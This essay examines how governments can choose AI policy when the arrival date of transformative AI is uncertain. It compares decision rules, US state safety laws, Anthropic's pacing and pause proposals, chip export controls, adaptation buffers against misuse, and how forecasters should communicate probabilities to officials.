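A government that maximises expected value should choose licensing under the concentrated forecast and institutions under the broad one. Institutions are worth 90 points more than licensing if AI arrives after year 10, and 30 to 50 points less if it arrives sooner. They are therefore the better choice once the chance of arrival after year 10 exceeds a threshold between 25% and 36%, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the earlier years. The chance of arrival after year 10 is 10% under the concentrated forecast and 35% under the broad one.

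Another rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum *regret*. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available for the actual arrival date. Licensing has a maximum regret of 90 (it scores 10 instead of 100 if AI comes late), while institutions have a maximum of 50, so this rule favours institutions. It needs no probabilities, which is useful when experts disagree about them, but it would still favour institutions if late arrival had only a 1% chance.

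The regret rule also has the odd feature that removing one policy can reverse the ranking of the other two. If the legislature refuses to fund new institutions, the best score for late arrival is 40, so the largest regret from licensing falls to 30, while the largest regret from reporting and testing is 40. Licensing was the worst of the three policies by this rule and is now the better of the remaining two, though its scores have not changed.

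The third rule is to set a minimum acceptable score and choose the policy that reaches it in the most scenarios. With a minimum of 35, only the reporting and testing policy passes for every date. With a minimum of 45, it fails for every date, while licensing and institutions each pass for two of the three periods. Officials should therefore agree on the minimum before they see the scores. People who favour slowing AI down often reason this way. One told Elmore that a worldwide slowdown would work in more possible futures than any other plan.

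If one policy scored best for every date, all the decision rules would favour it, but they lead to different choices when policies do very well at some dates and badly at others. Expected value is the best guide for a government that trusts its probabilities, but one person's judgement can change the probability of late dates by ten percentage points. Under the broad forecast, a change of that size would be enough to make licensing the better choice. A government whose best choice could change this easily should give some weight to each policy's worst outcome and look for ways to combine the policies.

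### Laws that help at any date

Incident reporting and outside testing come closest to being useful no matter when AI arrives. They apply to models that already exist, and they cost little compared with what frontier companies spend. Three US states now require some form of them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
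| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | – | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audits | No | No | From January 2028 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives California's deadlines, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* gives New York's, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives Illinois's.

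None of these laws requires anyone to decide whether AGI has arrived. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, defines catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A regulator can apply that definition in 2027 or 2047.

The audits are more sensitive to the date. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the later start gives companies time to build their compliance programmes. The broad forecast gives an 8% chance that transformative AI arrives before the audit requirement begins, and a 20% chance that it arrives before the first year of audits ends. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder is two months before the requirement begins. A year's delay is reasonable for a law that might be in force for decades, but a government that takes early arrival seriously would want some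 outside checks in the meantime.

These laws also rely on compute thresholds that will become outdated. Most of the Illinois requirements apply to large developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Wilson Sonsini. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, then in about two years a company could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with a tenth of the computation. A new company that trained only such models would fall outside the law. Lawfare complains more generally that many state and federal bills treat AI as a fixed technology. California partly addresses this by letting a state agency recommend changes to the key definitions.

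That remedy resembles the advice of David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology. He saw that governments tend to act either too early, when they know too little, or too late, when the technology is hard to change. He advised them to use measures they can reverse, and to revise those measures as they learn.

### A speed limit

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in September that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he proposed five elements for a law, while rejecting a pause as infeasible and undesirable (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the details:

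- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
- A much stronger model would have to wait before it could help to improve later models.
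- The government would moderate how fast AI advances across the whole industry.

Assessments, testing and evaluators are useful at any date, provided somebody has trained the testers in time. The waiting period suits an unknown date because it begins only when a company finishes a much stronger model, whether in 2027 or 2040, and imposes almost no burden until then.

Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). If companies go through four generations of models between automated AI research and superintelligence, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 8 to 12 months in total, which could nearly double the 12 months that Ajeya Cotra thinks people might have. Waits of 14 days would add eight weeks. These figures are upper limits, since the previous model can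 keep doing research during each wait.

Anthropic's wait is also a day shorter than California's normal deadline for reporting incidents. If the company discovered a serious problem on the first day of the wait, it could legally report the problem after the model had started work on its successor. Under the 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois, regulators would have at least 11 days to react before the wait ended.

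Amodei doesn't think voluntary limits are enough, because one company that ignores them could put everyone at risk. But a law may not come soon. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and the political scientist Steven Cohen told *Newsweek* that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Another scholar, Shobita Parthasarathy, thought Republicans might now cooperate on AI safety, though. If a law has to wait for the next president, the chance that transformative AI arrives first is 20% under the broad forecast.

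This makes state power more important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mainly be a floor that states could exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's own standard of caution far too low. A floor is also better when nobody knows the date, because a law that stopped states from going further would leave Congress as the only body able to correct a mistake, and Congress has taken years to pass anything on AI.

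### Preparing a brake

A government can prepare for a slowdown without starting one. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic called in June for a mechanism that would let companies and governments slow or pause frontier development together. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes the proposal as asking the industry to agree on a brake before needing one.

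Most of the preparation is finding ways for rivals to check that the others have really stopped. In his 80000_Hours interview, Ord gives an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted fewer nuclear bombers, and after years of thought negotiators came up with sawing the planes in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord complains that many people who call an AI agreement impossible to verify have spent less than a day on the question. Possible methods include inspections, chips that can report their location, and both sides destroying equal amounts of computing power. Developing these methods costs little but takes a long time, so the work should start under either forecast.

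Advocates disagree about when to ask for the pause itself. A commenter on Elmore's post cited the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that campaigning too early could spoil the chance of an agreement when it matters most, while AI is improving extremely fast. Elmore replied that nobody can time a campaign that precisely, and that the public needs years to get used to the idea of a pause. Shulman's worry is more serious for a pause that starts early and causes visible economic losses for a decade than for early discussion of one.

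Ord is similarly uncertain about a moratorium, which he prefers to a pause because development would not resume by default. Chips could pile up while companies waited just below the limit, ready to race. The moratorium could also become normal, discourage investment and grow easier to maintain.

### Measures that can backfire

US controls on selling advanced chips to China may help if transformative AI arrives soon and do harm if it arrives late. In the short run they limit how much computing power Chinese companies can buy. But they give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had 13 years to get good at making chips. Ord writes in the Forethought essay that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls, but was focused on earlier arrival dates.

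Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controls are worth +10 if AI arrives before year 3, +4 in years 3 to 10 and −15 after that. Their expected value is +2.3 under the concentrated forecast and −0.8 under the broad one. Officials who agree completely about how the controls work could therefore still disagree about whether to have them.

Collingridge's advice is less helpful here. A government can lift the controls in 2032, but it can't get rid of the factories China has built because of them. A review date is still worth having, as long as officials remember that most of the damage may be permanent by the time they see it.

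Amodei wants stronger controls that cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and he wants to block China's remote access to data centres. Restricting the equipment would make it harder for China to build its own industry, which could postpone the backfire for years, though it would also give China more reason to develop its own machines. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told Wiblin that officials have never agreed on what the controls are for. Without a goal, they can't say which dates matter. A lead over China in 2028 might justify the risk of a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035, but someone who wants a lasting lead has to give that risk full weight.

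Drastic domestic measures can have the same problem. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extreme measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI is more like electricity or the internet, which had powerful but gradual effects. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. A later essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, notes that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

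### Using the time before a danger spreads

AI that terrorists could misuse has no ingredient that stays scarce the way uranium does. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains that the first model with a dangerous ability may need an enormous computing cluster, but that matching it soon becomes cheap. Often, within a couple of years, the same ability can run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. Governments that tried to keep such an ability scarce forever would have to monitor a growing number of people and would become less likely to succeed.

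Toner instead proposes using the *adaptation buffer*, the time between when people can see a dangerous ability coming and when it is widely available. During that time a government can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and help power companies and hospitals improve their computer security.

If an ability first costs *F* dollars, attackers can afford *A* dollars, and the cost falls by a factor of *k* each year, the buffer lasts

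log(*F*/*A*) / log(*k*) years.

For example, an ability that costs $100 million at first will cost $100,000 after three years if the price falls tenfold each year. If faster AI research makes the price fall thirtyfold each year, it will reach $100,000 in only two years. A 30-month programme to secure the power grid would finish six months before the price reached that level in the first case and six months after in the second.

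Like an AI company that uses a capability threshold, a government that relies on the buffer does not have to forecast the arrival date but is still vulnerable to fast progress. Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the release of models that anyone can download, and researchers can spot dangerous abilities earlier, for instance through trials of how much AI helps novices with biology. If each method added six months to the shorter buffer, the grid programme would finish with six months to spare.

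Toner is pessimistic about how the world would fare if several new threats, an economic upheaval and a possible loss of control all came within a few years. Toner is also less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI takeover, because people have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than themselves. Policies aimed at the few companies with the largest computing clusters make more sense for that danger.

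The wider idea predates Toner's term. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling which systems companies build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks good uses.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They would like governments to ask how to make trials faster, instead of ignoring the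 delay or treating it as fixed.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, slow organisations would blunt the effects of a sudden jump in ability, which gives some protection against early arrival. The same slowness is also a reason to hurry, because defences that depend on changing hospitals, utilities and government departments will take a long time too, and an attacker with a capable model doesn't have to wait for them.

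People who expect an intelligence explosion and those who doubt it disagree mainly about whether AI can do open-ended research. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. That result counts against a very early explosion, though METR's evidence from inside Anthropic points the other way, and neither settles how long the present limits will last. The two sides disagree less about what to do. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's proposals also combine duties for developers with investment in society's resilience to biological and cyber threats. Stockpiles and secure software would be useful under either view, and they would help against ordinary pandemics and criminals even if AI never became dangerous.

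### How should forecasters talk to officials and the public?

Ord thinks most people hear a single forecast year as the point after which they can complain that nothing happened, even if forecasters hope they will hear it as a median. He expects some of these complaints in 2027 because of how the press reported *AI 2027*.

A forecaster who names the most likely year from a broad forecast is likely to seem wrong, even if the forecast is accurate. In the running example, the broad forecast peaks in early 2028, but there is an 80% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

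If AI arrives late, new institutions and long research programmes will have time to work. But if officials decide in 2029 that warnings of AI arriving soon were false, they may cut those programmes just as they become most valuable. Ord fears that people who work on AI risk could have lost much of their influence this way by 2035. He advises them to be less willing to say things now that would discredit them if AI takes longer.

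Elmore prefers to say as little as possible about dates, because they cause panic and lead people to argue about the forecast instead of the danger. In tlevin's experience, careful forecasts have helped get governments' attention, and a specific scenario can counter the feeling that nothing can be done. Both the harms and the benefits seem real, which suggests giving officials the probabilities along with actions to take for each.

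A briefing based on the broad forecast could say that there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI before the next president takes office, so the government needs an emergency plan now. It could also say that there is about a one-in-three chance that transformative AI is more than ten years away, so the government should also start on institutions that take that long to build. An official who hears both is less likely to see the uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

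Wording also affects how much people think they disagree. Ord notes that people who worry about early arrival say the world *could* change within a few years, while more cautious people say ten or twenty years is *more likely*. Both statements are true on his own forecast. An official who hears them from two experts may think one expert must be wrong and fund whichever view sounds more sensible.

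Forecasters can also tell people in advance to expect an uneventful year. The chance that 2027 will pass without transformative AI is 92% under the broad forecast and nearly 100% under the concentrated one. If forecasters publish those figures now, a quiet 2027 will match the forecasts, and officials will have less reason to cancel the emergency plan for 2028.
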